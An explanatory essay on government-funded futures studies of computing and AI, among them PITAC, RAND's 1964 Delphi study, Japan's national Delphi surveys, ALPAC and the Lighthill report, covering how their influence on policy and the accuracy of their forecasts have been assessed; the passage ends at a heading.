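# Government-funded futures studies of computing and what they changed in policy

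## What a government futures study is and how to tell whether it mattered

A government futures study is a publicly funded enquiry into how a technology may develop and what a government should do about it. Since the 1960s the United States, Japan and the countries of western Europe have paid for many such studies on computing and artificial intelligence. Some were largely the work of one man, while others drew on questionnaires to thousands of specialists. Nearly all had a client, the official or body that asked for the study and had the power to act on it, such as a research council that could stop a grant or a legislature that could pass a law.

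It is hard to establish whether the client acted because of the study. Officials cite studies to support decisions they had already made, and people who write studies tend to believe their work influenced whatever happened next.

### Four kinds of study

A technology forecast is a statement that a capability will exist by a given date or at a given cost. Forecasters work from trend data or from expert judgement, which they often collect with a Delphi survey. In a Delphi survey, the same experts answer a questionnaire over several rounds and see the group's anonymous answers between rounds. Havas (2011), in *Governing policy processes and foresight*, describes the classical form of forecasting, in which a small circle of futurologists and technical experts extends visible trends towards a single future, and economic planners in firms or ministries use the result.

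Technology assessment starts later, when a technology exists or soon will. Assessors work out its likely effects on jobs, privacy or the environment, and the options open to lawmakers. They use workshops, interviews and surveys, often including people the technology will affect. Plekhanov and Lim (2025), in the United Nations report *Technology Foresight and Technology Assessment for Sustainable Development*, put the typical horizon at three to five years. The usual client is a parliament, and the model for other such agencies was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which the US Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995. Its main readers were congressional staff, while members received a one-page version affectionately known as the "Senator-sized summary", according to an interview in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*.

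In a foresight programme, many experts and interested parties discuss possible futures in public in order to set research priorities. Havas uses the term only for exercises that are meant to lead to action, consider more than one future and are participatory. He counts an exercise as participatory only if its organisers involve at least two different groups (researchers and business people, for example), circulate preliminary results to outsiders and ask for their views. Participants often compare choices using scenarios, which are detailed descriptions of possible futures rather than predictions. The client, typically a science ministry, receives a list of priorities, and the participants make new contacts.

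Another kind of study is the strategic plan, in which an agency sets out goals, milestones and costs for a programme it intends to run. The agency's own staff and advisers supply the content, and the main readers are the people who approve the budget. A date in such a plan is partly a forecast, partly a promise and partly a bid for funding. The plan's influence is easy to find but hard to interpret, because the plan and the decision come from the same agency.

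Real studies mix these elements. Plekhanov and Lim concede that their table contrasting assessment with foresight exaggerates the differences, and that assessment offices have long borrowed Delphi surveys and scenarios from foresight practitioners.

### One study from commission to budget

The President's Information Technology Advisory Committee (PITAC) left enough documents to trace most of the course of a study. Congress had provided for the committee in law, its members came from universities and the computer industry, and its client was President Clinton. The committee delivered an interim report in August 1998 and sent Clinton the final version, *Information Technology Research* (1999), on 24 February 1999. It argued that the federal government spent too little on long-term, fundamental research in computing. It asked for an extra $1.37 billion over five years and a strategic initiative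 to spend it on, according to a summary by the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents the field's academic departments and laboratories.

The White House responded before the committee issued its final report. In *Information Technology for the Twenty-First Century* (1999), a White House working draft dated 24 January, Clinton and Vice President Gore proposed an initiative called IT2, which would raise spending on information technology research by $366 million, or 28 percent, in the next budget. In the covering letter of its final report, the committee told Clinton that it was "enthusiastically supportive" of the programme, which he had announced a month earlier.

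The committee's proposal lost something at each handover, and the next was to Congress. James Sensenbrenner, chairman of the House science committee, introduced his own bill to fund such research. His committee also asked the Congressional Budget Office for a second opinion. The office's *Current Investments in Innovation in the Information Technology Sector* (1999) pointed to a surge of private research money and raised the question of how much a federal programme could add to it. By CRA's count, Congress then gave the National Science Foundation $90 million for fundamental research, $20 million less than the foundation had requested, plus $36 million for very fast computers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, got $30 million, less than half of what it wanted. The Energy Department had asked for $70 million for scientific simulation and got nothing.

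The early stages of a study (choosing the question, choosing the experts, drafting) usually leave less of a record, and the best evidence on them comes from Britain. Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler (2008), in *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme*, reviewed eight projects of the UK government's Foresight programme. They found that trouble tended to begin with a loosely framed question. The project team would commission many expert reviews, find that they did not form a coherent whole, and write the report alone. Some participants complained that lead researchers called on favoured colleagues. A few described pressure to change the tone of politically awkward findings, though most of the researchers accepted this as part of working for government. After the launch, the most common difficulty was that nobody took responsibility for the result. "There was a fanfare and then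 it went flat," one interviewee said of a project on brain science. The projects that lasted had each found a department willing to take them on.

### The test of influence

Four questions help to separate a study that changed something from one that merely came before it.

One test is whether the study left a documentary trace, such as a citation in a committee report, a budget document or a minister's speech. Without one, the only evidence is somebody's word. A researcher on a Foresight project about transport told Dunleavy and colleagues that the Department for Transport had worked the project's scenarios into its business planning, but they could find nobody at the department to confirm it. A trace alone proves little, however. *Use of Policy Information and Analysis in the Congress* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, counted analysis as used if decision-makers were aware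 of it when they decided. Almost any analysis that reaches a legislator would meet that standard, whether or not it affected the decision.

One test of whether a study influenced a decision is whether the study came first. In a later review of IT2, PITAC wrote that the President's budget request and the Sensenbrenner bill both directly addressed the recommendations in its February 1999 report. But the request was already public in January, so if the committee influenced the White House, it did so through its interim report of August 1998 or through unrecorded conversations.

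The more groups pressed for the same change, the less of it anyone can credit to the study. Computing researchers sought more money for computing research through their association, and the agencies had requests of their own.

No document can show what would have happened without the study. The best available substitute is to compare the outcome with the previous year's budget, with a country that commissioned no such study, or with the recommendations that the same client ignored. For IT2, some increase would probably have come anyway, given how many people wanted one, but the committee probably deserves credit for the size of the increase and its emphasis on long-term research. The committee probably influenced the President's request much more than what Congress finally funded.

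Dunleavy and colleagues evaluated the eight British projects in a similar way. They held fifty interviews, ran web surveys and searched government, university and press sources for citations, to check people's claims against written records. The clearest success was *Future Flooding*, a study of flood risk over the next 30 to 100 years. It fed into a national strategy, and civil servants said it had "partially influenced" the Treasury's decision to raise spending on flood defence to £800 million a year. The reviewers struggled to find any major effect inside government from *Cognitive Systems*, the project closest to artificial intelligence, though it helped shape later programmes at the research councils. These results are probably somewhat generous, since the Foresight unit commissioned the review and many of the interviewees had worked on the projects.

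### Direct influence, indirect influence and legitimation

A study that passes all four questions had direct influence. It led to a specific decision, such as a law, a budget line or a cancelled programme, that would probably not have been made without it. Influence is indirect when a study changes ideas, vocabulary, contacts or staff in ways that shape later decisions, but no single act can be attributed to it. Legitimation is the use of a study to justify a decision the client has already made or already wants.

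Policy scholars make much the same distinctions under other names. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) adopts a scheme from Carol Weiss, who studied how governments use research. It distinguishes instrumental use (roughly, direct influence), conceptual use (indirect influence) and tactical use (which includes legitimation). A fourth category, imposed use, covers cases where a rule obliges officials to apply research. For example, a 2001 South Korean law made regular foresight exercises compulsory and required the government to carry their results into science policy, according to Cassingena Harper's *Impact of technology foresight* (2013). Alkin and King, in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, describe one more category, "process use", which is whatever people gain from having taken part. It suits foresight programmes particularly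 well. The National Research Council's committee also warned that the categories blur in practice and that officials often could not say which of them applied.

Direct influence is likely to be rare. Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, listed the conditions under which a commissioned study can settle a decision. Someone with the authority to decide must face a well-defined choice that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear and well supported, arrive while the decision is still open, and not go against any strong political interest. She called this an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances" and thought that most studies had no noticeable effect. Patashnik (2019), in *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis*, notes that empirical work on Congress has uniformly found little independent effect of policy analysis on what legislators do. He nevertheless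 thinks the usual pessimism is overdone, because critics judge Congress by a standard it could never meet.

Weiss believed that research mostly influences policy slowly, as its concepts pass into general circulation and change what officials regard as a problem. She did not find this especially comforting, since half-true and oversimplified ideas spread just as well. When she interviewed committee staff for *Congressional committees as users of analysis* (Weiss, 1989), they told her that they used analysis mainly for political advantage, but also took it seriously as a warning of trouble and as guidance on particular points. There was little sign that it led them to rethink an issue. Perhaps people do not notice where their ideas come from, in which case interviews would miss this kind of influence. Even so, a study that failed to produce a decision should not be credited with "indirect influence"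 without evidence, such as a phrase that turns up in later documents or a panel member who goes on to run the programme.

Cassingena Harper sorts the effects of foresight into immediate ones, such as new contacts among participants; intermediate ones; and ultimate ones, such as a country's better record in innovation. Later effects are harder to attribute to foresight, so evaluations have mostly measured the new contacts.

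Legitimation can have some value. The National Research Council's committee observed that once one side in a dispute argues from a study, the other side finds it harder to ignore the evidence. A minister who commissions a report for political cover may therefore start an unplanned debate about the evidence.

### When clients listen

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, offer the best-known account of why clients use some advice and ignore the rest. They argue that advice needs three properties, all of them in the eye of the user:

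- **Salience** is relevance to a choice that the user actually faces, at the right scale and the right moment. Advice can come too early as well as too late.
- **Credibility** means that the user finds the work technically sound. Few users can judge this for themselves, so they go by who took part and by how often the same people have been right before.
- **Legitimacy** means that the user regards the process as fair, with a hearing for the interests and values at stake. (It has nothing to do with legitimation, in spite of the name.)

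A study that does too poorly on any one of these is likely to fail, however well it does on the other two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had plenty of science behind it, but the parties to the biodiversity treaty had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it.

The three conditions conflict with each other. If the client helps to frame the questions, the answers will be more useful but will also look more political. If the experts exclude the client to protect their independence, they may spend two years on a question that nobody needs to decide. Including more participants makes the process fairer but can shift the study away from what the client wanted to know. The team's follow-up paper, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), states the problem more bluntly: "most efforts to enhance one succeed at the expense of the others". Erica Goldman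 quotes this line in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), where she applies the three conditions to OTA.

A careful division of labour can sometimes avoid the problem. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state water managers chose the questions for a computer model of their aquifer, while government geologists kept control of the modelling and its peer review. A local water manager and a county official acted as go-betweens for the two groups. Everyone was willing to use the resulting model.

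The team's cases come from water management, El Niño forecasting, crop research and fisheries, and none involves computing. There is also a risk of circularity, since one can always say that an ignored report must have lacked salience. And policy-makers may not think in these terms. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy* draws on more than seventy interviews in the urban water sector and concludes that officials care about whether advice is applicable, comprehensive, timely and accessible. Applicability and timeliness amount to salience. Credibility and fairness are missing from the list, which suggests that researchers worry about them more than their readers do. PITAC would fit that pattern. Its members came from the field that stood to receive the money, an obvious weakness in both credibility and fairness, but their interim report was timely, reaching the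 White House about five months before a budget proposal.

### The main studies, 1964 to 2026

Some of these studies don't fit neatly into one of the four kinds. The ALPAC and Lighthill reports, for instance, each judged a field of research and included a forecast as part of that judgment.

| Year | Study | Client |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | RAND Corporation's long-range forecasting study | No single client; RAND lived mainly on US Air Force contracts |
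| 1966 | ALPAC report on machine translation | US agencies that funded the research |
| 1971 | Japan's first national Delphi survey | Science and Technology Agency |
| 1973 | Lighthill report on artificial intelligence | British Science Research Council |
| 1978 | Nora-Minc report on the computerisation of society | President of France |
| 1980 | Study group report on machine intelligence and robotics | NASA |
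| 1981–1987 | OTA reports on information systems, electronic surveillance and computer security | US Congress |
| 1982 | Alvey report on advanced information technology | British Department of Industry |
| 1995 | First reports of the UK Technology Foresight programme | Office of Science and Technology |
| 1999 | PITAC report on information technology research | US President |
| 2001 | Scenarios for ambient intelligence | European Commission |
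| 2021 | Final report of the National Security Commission on AI | US Congress and President |
| 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report | About thirty governments |

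## How the forecasts were made and how accurate they were

Forecasters either asked experts for dates or extended a trend. Several groups have since counted how many old forecasts came true, and their results range from a tenth to nine-tenths. Much of that variation comes from differences in how they counted.

### Asking the experts

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi survey and in 1963 tried using it to forecast the next fifty years. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the experiment almost question by question. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of those respondents were RAND staff or consultants. The respondents formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires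 about two months apart, and on average fourteen or fifteen of its members returned each one.

On the science panel the rounds went like this:

1. In the first questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked for inventions and discoveries that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They condensed the answers into 49 items.
2. In the second, each expert divided 100 points of probability for each item among a series of periods, the last of them after 2013. From this Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which, in that expert's opinion, the item had an even chance of having happened. They then found the median, which is the middle answer, and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest quarter of the answers and the latest quarter. Reliable weather forecasts had a median of 1975 and quartiles of 1972 and 1988.
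3. In the third, they announced the ten items on which the panel more or less agreed and invited objections. They put 17 of the others to the panel again, some in new words, and asked anyone whose date fell outside the main range to explain why.
4. In the fourth, the experts saw the majority view next to the dissenters' reasons. They gave two final dates for each remaining item, one for an even chance and one for a 90 percent chance.

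Gordon and Helmer kept the experts apart so that eloquence, seniority and pressure to agree with the majority would influence their answers less. The answers converged, and by the last round the typical gap between the upper and lower quartiles had shrunk to five-eighths of its original width.

It is unclear how much of this came from better reasoning. The median forecast for the widespread use of drugs to change personality went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 in three rounds. Over the same months, some panel members came and went and Gordon and Helmer reworded the question. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they could not explain the shift. They also regretted not pressing dissenters harder for their reasons, since a median gives little weight to a lone dissenter who turns out to be right. They chose which items to keep, and the automation panel's final list does not include pocket-sized personal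 computers, which were among its early suggestions.

Later surveys show the same narrowing. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba examined how repeating the questionnaire affected answers in a recent Japanese Delphi survey. Opinions converged, most of all on dates, and for about a fifth of the topics the expected date became two or three years later.

### A machine with an IQ above 150

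The automation panel's forecast for one item changed as Gordon and Helmer reworded it. The item was originally "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". No one could have determined the year in which that came true, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced it with something testable, a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median became 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000. They presented the item as an example of what careful wording could achieve.

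In 1990 no computer could take such a test. The first programs able to read ordinary printed questions and the diagrams beside them were the general-purpose language models of the 2020s, so the panel's forecast was about thirty years too early. The fourth and last questionnaire made the forecast worse. The middle half of the answers extended to 2025 after the third questionnaire, which roughly covers what happened, but only to 2000 after the fourth.

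The automation panel was also unusually confident. Across the whole study, the gap between the lower and upper quartiles averaged about as many years as the gap from 1964 to the median, and a third of it fell before the median. A median of 1990, 26 years ahead, would normally have had quartiles of about 1981 and 2007. The automation panel's range was ten years narrower.

Other forecasts were more accurate, though how much more depends on whether the date counts. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short retrospective published by RAND itself, lists oral contraceptives, artificial organs and automated translators among the predictions that came true. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the forecasts had automatic translating machines improving world communication by 1984. That forecast counts as correct if the only test is whether such machines exist today, however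 late they arrived.

### Extending a trend

If a quantity has grown at a steady rate for years, a forecaster can predict its future values by extending the curve. For example, if the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every year, then after ten years a dollar buys 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much.

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. A forecast that assumes doubling every year predicts a thousandfold improvement in ten years. If doubling takes eighteen months, the improvement is only about a hundredfold, and the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten. The date is less wrong, because the thousandfold improvement still arrives after fifteen years. This is one reason forecasts of computer hardware have tended to look good in retrospect, and why planners, including those who later projected costs and hardware for NASA, liked the technique.

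Extrapolating trends works less well for predicting how computers will be used. A curve of cost or speed gives the price of a calculation in 1990 but doesn't show whether anyone will have written a program that can pass an intelligence test. There was no curve for that in 1964, because no machine had a score to start from. The hardware trend is a fair guide to uses that need only cheaper machines, such as bookkeeping, but forecasters still have to ask experts about uses that also need an invention.

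Experts can forecast less accurately than an extrapolation of past trends, even when they have one available. RAND's population panel expected growth to slow, and the middle half of its estimates lay entirely below the line that past growth implied. Its median estimate for 2000 was 5.1 billion people, about a billion too low. The panel did not expect the population to reach eight billion until 2100, but Bauman points out that it had reached 7.8 billion by 2020.

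### What counts as a hit

The longest official record is Japanese. The government has run a national Delphi survey roughly every five years since 1971, first through its Science and Technology Agency and now through the ministry for education and science. During the ninth survey, in 2009 and 2010, the ministry's expert panels went back over the topics in the first five and sorted them into fully realised, partly realised and not realised. About 70 percent had come true, according to the Institute for Future Technology's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), provided that partly realised topics count. The same publication shows how each survey stood about twenty years on:

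| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1970) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1991) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fifth survey scored slightly higher than the first on the generous count, 68 percent against 64, but only about a third as high on the strict count. Whether Japanese forecasting held steady or got much worse therefore depends on how the middle column is counted, and that is where the panels had the most room for judgement. The panels were also preparing the next survey, which gave them some reason to judge the earlier ones favourably.

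Neither count measures exactly how often the forecasts were right. The surveys cover up to thirty years ahead, so some topics were not yet due after twenty. A topic could also count as realised even if it came true fifteen years off its forecast date. Later surveys included more fundamental science, which may explain part of the fall in the first column.

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, listed a hundred technical innovations as very likely by 2000. It brought together five years of work on the future at the Hudson Institute, which Kahn, a former RAND strategist, had founded. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright scored the forecasts in 2002. Eight experts from industry and universities graded each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), with 2 meaning "Okay" and 3 meaning "Not Yet". Albright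 counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent met that standard.

That threshold is stricter than it looks. If six judges thought a forecast had come true and gave it a 2, while two gave it a 3, the average would be 2.25 and the forecast would fail. Only a "Bingo", the score reserved for truly remarkable predictions, could offset a doubter's 3. The judges were therefore grading how impressive a forecast was as well as whether it was right. But some forecasts were worded so loosely ("new techniques for keeping physically fit") that a lenient judge could count almost anything as fulfilling them.

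Even so, Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the claims that these innovations were very likely. That alone could mean only that they thought each had a good chance, so Muehlhauser looks to their next list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would have bet at odds of up to five to one, or 83 percent. He infers that they must have put the first hundred higher still. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a private foundation that wanted to know how far it could rely on long-range forecasts in its giving.

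The highest accuracy scores come from the US Army. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts for the year 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, including an Army planning project and a war novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded them from 0 to 1. A forecast scored 1 if someone, anywhere in the world, had built the system and qualified it in tests, offered it for sale or fielded it experimentally. The average score was 0.76, and 81 percent of the forecasts scored at least 0.5. The share that had pointed to a promising and active line of research was 89 percent.

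The last figure deserves little weight. A forecast could pass because laboratories were still spending money on the idea, and Kott was the chief scientist of the Army's main research laboratory and Perconti its director. They also settled disagreements among the scorers themselves, giving extra weight to those they considered most knowledgeable. When they prepared the list, they left out statements too vague to grade, which probably raised the score, and deleted the forecasters' caveats, which probably lowered it. They acknowledge that nobody counted the technologies the forecasters had failed to foresee, which is a bigger gap.

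### Computing compared with other fields

In all the scorings, forecasts about information technology did better than the rest. In Albright's results, as Kott and Perconti report them, about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, against less than half in every other field. The best-rated items included cheap worldwide communication and "pervasive business use of computers". The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap in their own data. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles scored 0.65. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004, or 0.035 if a score of exactly one half counts as a miss).

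Albright's explanation was that the trends towards cheaper and more capable computing were already visible in 1967. That fits the arithmetic of doubling, although Kott and Perconti think the reasons are "far from obvious". Part of the gap they found comes from how they built their list. It included a forecast that lasers would be able to shoot down aircraft from the air, and another that there would be no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. It also had a similar pair for electromagnetic guns. At most one forecast in each pair could come true, which lowered the average for weapons. But these were only four of the 43 statements, so their effect on the overall gap is small.

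Neither scoring shows much about whether forecasters could foresee how people would use computers. Under the Army's rules, a single tested system counted, whether or not anyone adopted it. "Pervasive business use" is a forecast about use, but a safe one, since falling prices alone did much to bring it about. The forecast of an IQ machine was also about information technology.

### Getting the date right

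The US Office of the Secretary of Defense paid the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, to study how well forecasters had predicted when things would happen. Carie Mullins delivered the final report in August 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Mullins found that the method and the time horizon mattered more than most other features of a forecast. Quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than expert opinion did. Mullins also warned against forecasts without a date, a measure or a checkable event.

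In a 2013 journal article, Mullins, Fye and two colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. Forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 or 39 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for those eleven years or more ahead. The longer forecasts did worse despite having more room for error. A twenty-year forecast could miss by six years and still succeed, while a five-year forecast could miss by only eighteen months. With so narrow a window, a short-range result could easily depend on which year a scorer thought a technology had "arrived".

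This largely explains how the Army's forecasts could score 0.76 over an even longer horizon. The Army's scorers checked whether a technology existed by 2020, so one that had arrived in 2001 got full credit. Fye and colleagues would have marked the same forecast wrong because it was nineteen years off. Both figures mostly reflect the scoring rules, so neither proves whether long-range forecasting works.

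Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, later looked for better evidence and concluded that the existing retrospective studies, including all those above from outside Japan, shared many limitations. Old forecasts tend to be vague and seldom state a confidence level. There is usually no baseline either, such as a poll of ordinary experts from the same year, so a score of 45 percent could reflect great foresight or very little.

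### Accuracy and influence

These assessments cannot show whether accurate forecasts had more influence, because the assessors did not record what clients did with the forecasts. Japan comes closest to having evidence on both accuracy and influence. For *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, Yoda (2012) interviewed and surveyed experts about how the Japanese foresight exercises they had taken part in affected policy. But those five exercises were held between 1996 and 2007, and the ministry scored surveys from 1970 to 1991, so the two sets do not overlap. Participants' impressions are also weak evidence that a decision changed.

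The individual cases suggest that a study's influence on policy does not always depend on the accuracy of its forecasts. No client was waiting for RAND's 1964 study, and the accuracy of its forecasts was uneven. Yet Japan's government adopted its questionnaire technique within seven years, and Britain's did so in the 1990s. The study is therefore a good example of indirect influence, although the dates it predicted had little to do with the technique's spread. PITAC, the presidential committee on computing research, probably did affect a budget request, but its report mainly recommended spending more, which cannot be scored as a forecast. The most accurate forecasts, those of cheaper computing, may even have been among the least useful to officials, because the trend was already obvious.

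A forecast's influence may also make it less accurate. One of RAND's respondents objected that publishing some forecasts would make them true or false. Gordon and Helmer argued in reply that there is always at least one consistent forecast, meaning one whose stated chance is correct after it is announced. If *f*(*x*) is the chance of an event after someone announces that its chance is *x*, a forecast is consistent when *f*(*x*) = *x*. Suppose that a war has a 30 percent chance if nobody announces a forecast, and that each ten percentage points of announced risk frighten governments into reducing the real risk by five. Then *f*(*x*) = 0.3 − 0.5*x*, and the consistent forecast is 20 percent.

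That settles the logical puzzle but does not make the forecast easier to score later. RAND's panel on war put the median chance of another major war within 25 years at 20 percent, and its members thought their favoured precautions would cut that median by 70 percent. No such war occurred. The panel may have overestimated the risk, governments may have taken the right precautions, or the 80 percent chance of avoiding war may simply have come true, and someone scoring the forecast cannot tell which.

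## Reports that cut research funding: ALPAC and Lighthill, and the British reversal under Alvey

PITAC's request for computing money shrank at every stage between the White House and the final budget. A report that advises against a field of research can take effect in fewer stages, because a single funder can act on it by refusing the next application. Such a report does the most damage when an application is already waiting and the funder is undecided. The damage is greater if the reviewer is eminent and has no stake in the field, and if the conclusion is short enough for officials to repeat without having read the rest. These circumstances meet most of Carol Weiss's conditions for direct influence.

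The best-known computing reports linked to cuts in research funding are the American ALPAC report on machine translation, from 1966, and the British Lighthill report on artificial intelligence, from 1973. Researchers in both fields blamed them for a decade or more of lost funding. Both funders had doubts before they asked for the studies, so it's hard to say how much of the loss the reports caused.

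### ALPAC and the price of a translation

From the mid-1950s the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA paid for research on machine translation, mostly from Russian. In October 1963 the foundation's director, acting for all three, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Hutchins (1996) writes in the retrospective *ALPAC* that two of the committee's members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. Researchers still active in the field gave evidence but were not members.

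ALPAC's early choice of how to judge the research determined much of the outcome. *Language and Machines* (1966) accepted two grounds for supporting it, either as challenging science relevant to an agency's mission or as development that would soon save money or meet a practical need. Since the agencies had mostly paid for practical reasons, the committee applied the practical test. It therefore studied the whole translation market, including the human translators with whom computers would have to compete.

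The ALPAC report found that there were more translators than work for them. About 500 translators were registered with the federal employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation bureau, had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Scientists who regularly needed Russian papers could learn to read them in 200 hours or less. No intelligence agency had asked the committee for more money for human translation, and the committee was puzzled that several agencies wanted to spend more on machine translation.

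Machine translation also cost more than human translation. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division ran one of the few systems in regular use, and its editors had to correct the output by hand. The corrected translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for contract translators, and the average document took 109 days. The Joint Publications Research Service charged only $16 per 1,000 English words. English needs slightly more words than Russian, but the difference is too small to explain the gap in price. In a reading test on physics texts, people who used the raw machine output were 21 percent slower than those who used a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Editing the output reduced these gaps to 11 percent and 13 percent.

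The committee concluded that "there is no emergency in the field of translation." It added that no computer had translated general scientific text without human help and that none was likely to do so soon. It could not rule out a sudden breakthrough but thought one very unlikely.

This was right as a short-range forecast, and Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor, but he objects to the committee's comparisons. The committee printed samples from four general-purpose systems, two of them still prototypes, beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration, and remarked that the older ones read better. But the 1954 program could handle only a small, carefully restricted set of sentences. When the committee had translators edit machine output, eight found this harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six saw little difference, yet the main text quoted one unhappy translator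 at length. The committee also considered only the US government's needs, mainly for translation from Russian, and ignored the demand from international business.

People remembered the committee's estimate that the agencies had spent $20 million on machine translation and related work over ten years. Hutchins thinks the real sum for American research on machine translation was closer to $12 million or $13 million. The $20 million included work in Britain, linguistics at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation, a good deal of computer equipment and $59,000 for ALPAC itself. Even the lower figure was about what the government spent on all its translation in a year.

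### What happened to the money

Hutchins holds that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, but part of the decline came earlier. ALPAC's appendix shows that the Air Force, the largest funder, spent $1.5 million in 1959 and about $600,000 in each of 1962 and 1963. Its spending rose to $2 million in 1964, then fell to $680,000 in 1965, the year before publication. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964. Georgetown University, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, had received no funding since 1963. The National Science Foundation, however, was still making large new grants in the spring of 1965.

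Some projects continued after 1966, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. But Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, found only a small number of American institutions still working on machine translation. ALPAC probably turned a partial retreat into a lasting one, because any agency that wanted to start again would have had to explain why the National Academy of Sciences was wrong.

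ALPAC also recommended support for computational linguistics (the study of language with the help of computers). The Academy committee that reviewed the report, chaired by Harvey Brooks, feared that agencies would take it as a reason to stop funding this field as well. Pierce therefore wrote a statement in the field's favour, proposing $2.5 million to $3 million a year for four or five research centres. Brooks passed it on with the caveat that his committee had not weighed it against the National Science Foundation's other programmes. It was easier to advise a cut, because an agency could let a translation grant run out, while a new programme would have had to compete with existing ones for money.

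### Lighthill's three categories

In Britain, Donald Michie was waiting for a decision on his application for a computer. Michie, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, had founded a machine intelligence group at Edinburgh University. He wanted a PDP-10, made by the Digital Equipment Corporation, because most American AI laboratories used one and their programs would not run on British machines. The money would have to come from the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, and importing an expensive American computer was politically awkward.

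In September 1971 the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill, who held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge and was famous for his work on fluid flow. Lighthill had no background in AI, and the council wanted an outsider's opinion. He finished in July 1972. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) reports from Lighthill's papers that he later put the work at 39 days, for which he charged £12.60 a day. The council published his survey early the next year with replies from four other scientists. The collection is now available as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973).

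Lighthill divided the field into three categories, A, B and C. A was for advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people in a particular job, such as reading print, assembling products or working out the structure of a chemical. C was for computer-based research on the central nervous system, in which biologists and psychologists test theories of the brain by programming them. He thought both were worthwhile but had been disappointing so far. B was for the bridge between them, and also for "building robots", by which he meant any program or device that imitates a human ability without doing a useful job. This category included programs that played chess, stacked toy blocks or answered questions in English.

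Lighthill argued roughly that automation belongs with engineering and brain modelling with biology, so only a productive middle category, B, would justify treating the two as one field called artificial intelligence. Work in B had promised general methods of solving problems, but those methods had failed because of what he called the combinatorial explosion. He concluded that AI was not a coherent field and predicted that it would split over the next 25 years, with each part joining the discipline that used it.

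The number of sequences explodes because a program with *n* choices at each step must examine *n*ʳ sequences to look *r* steps ahead. With 30 choices, roughly what a chess player has, four steps give 810,000 sequences and eight give about 656 billion. A computer 900 times faster can look only two steps further in the same time, so faster hardware would not make blind search practical.

Programmers got round this with heuristics, rules of thumb that tell a program which choices to try first. Lighthill objected that people supplied the rules. The best chess programs played at the level of an English county club player, and he thought their skill came from the people who had supplied their methods for evaluating a position. He praised DENDRAL, an American program that inferred chemical structures from laboratory data, because its designers had put so much detailed chemistry into it. He also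 admired Terry Winograd's program for conversing in English about blocks on a table. But it needed a large computer to converse slowly about a very narrow subject, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending it to a wider one.

Lighthill named machine translation as the most notorious failure in artificial intelligence, citing the National Academy's 1966 review as proof. His negative report on the whole field in Britain thus relied partly on a negative American report about machine translation alone.

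Lighthill's forecasts were of mixed quality. Some respected scientists had written to him predicting general-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by 2000. He rightly thought such systems unrealistic before the end of the century. But he also thought the recognition of handwriting "completely out of reach", and banks had machines reading handwritten cheques in the 1990s. He declined to forecast the years after 2000, when general-purpose programs did arrive.

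### The replies

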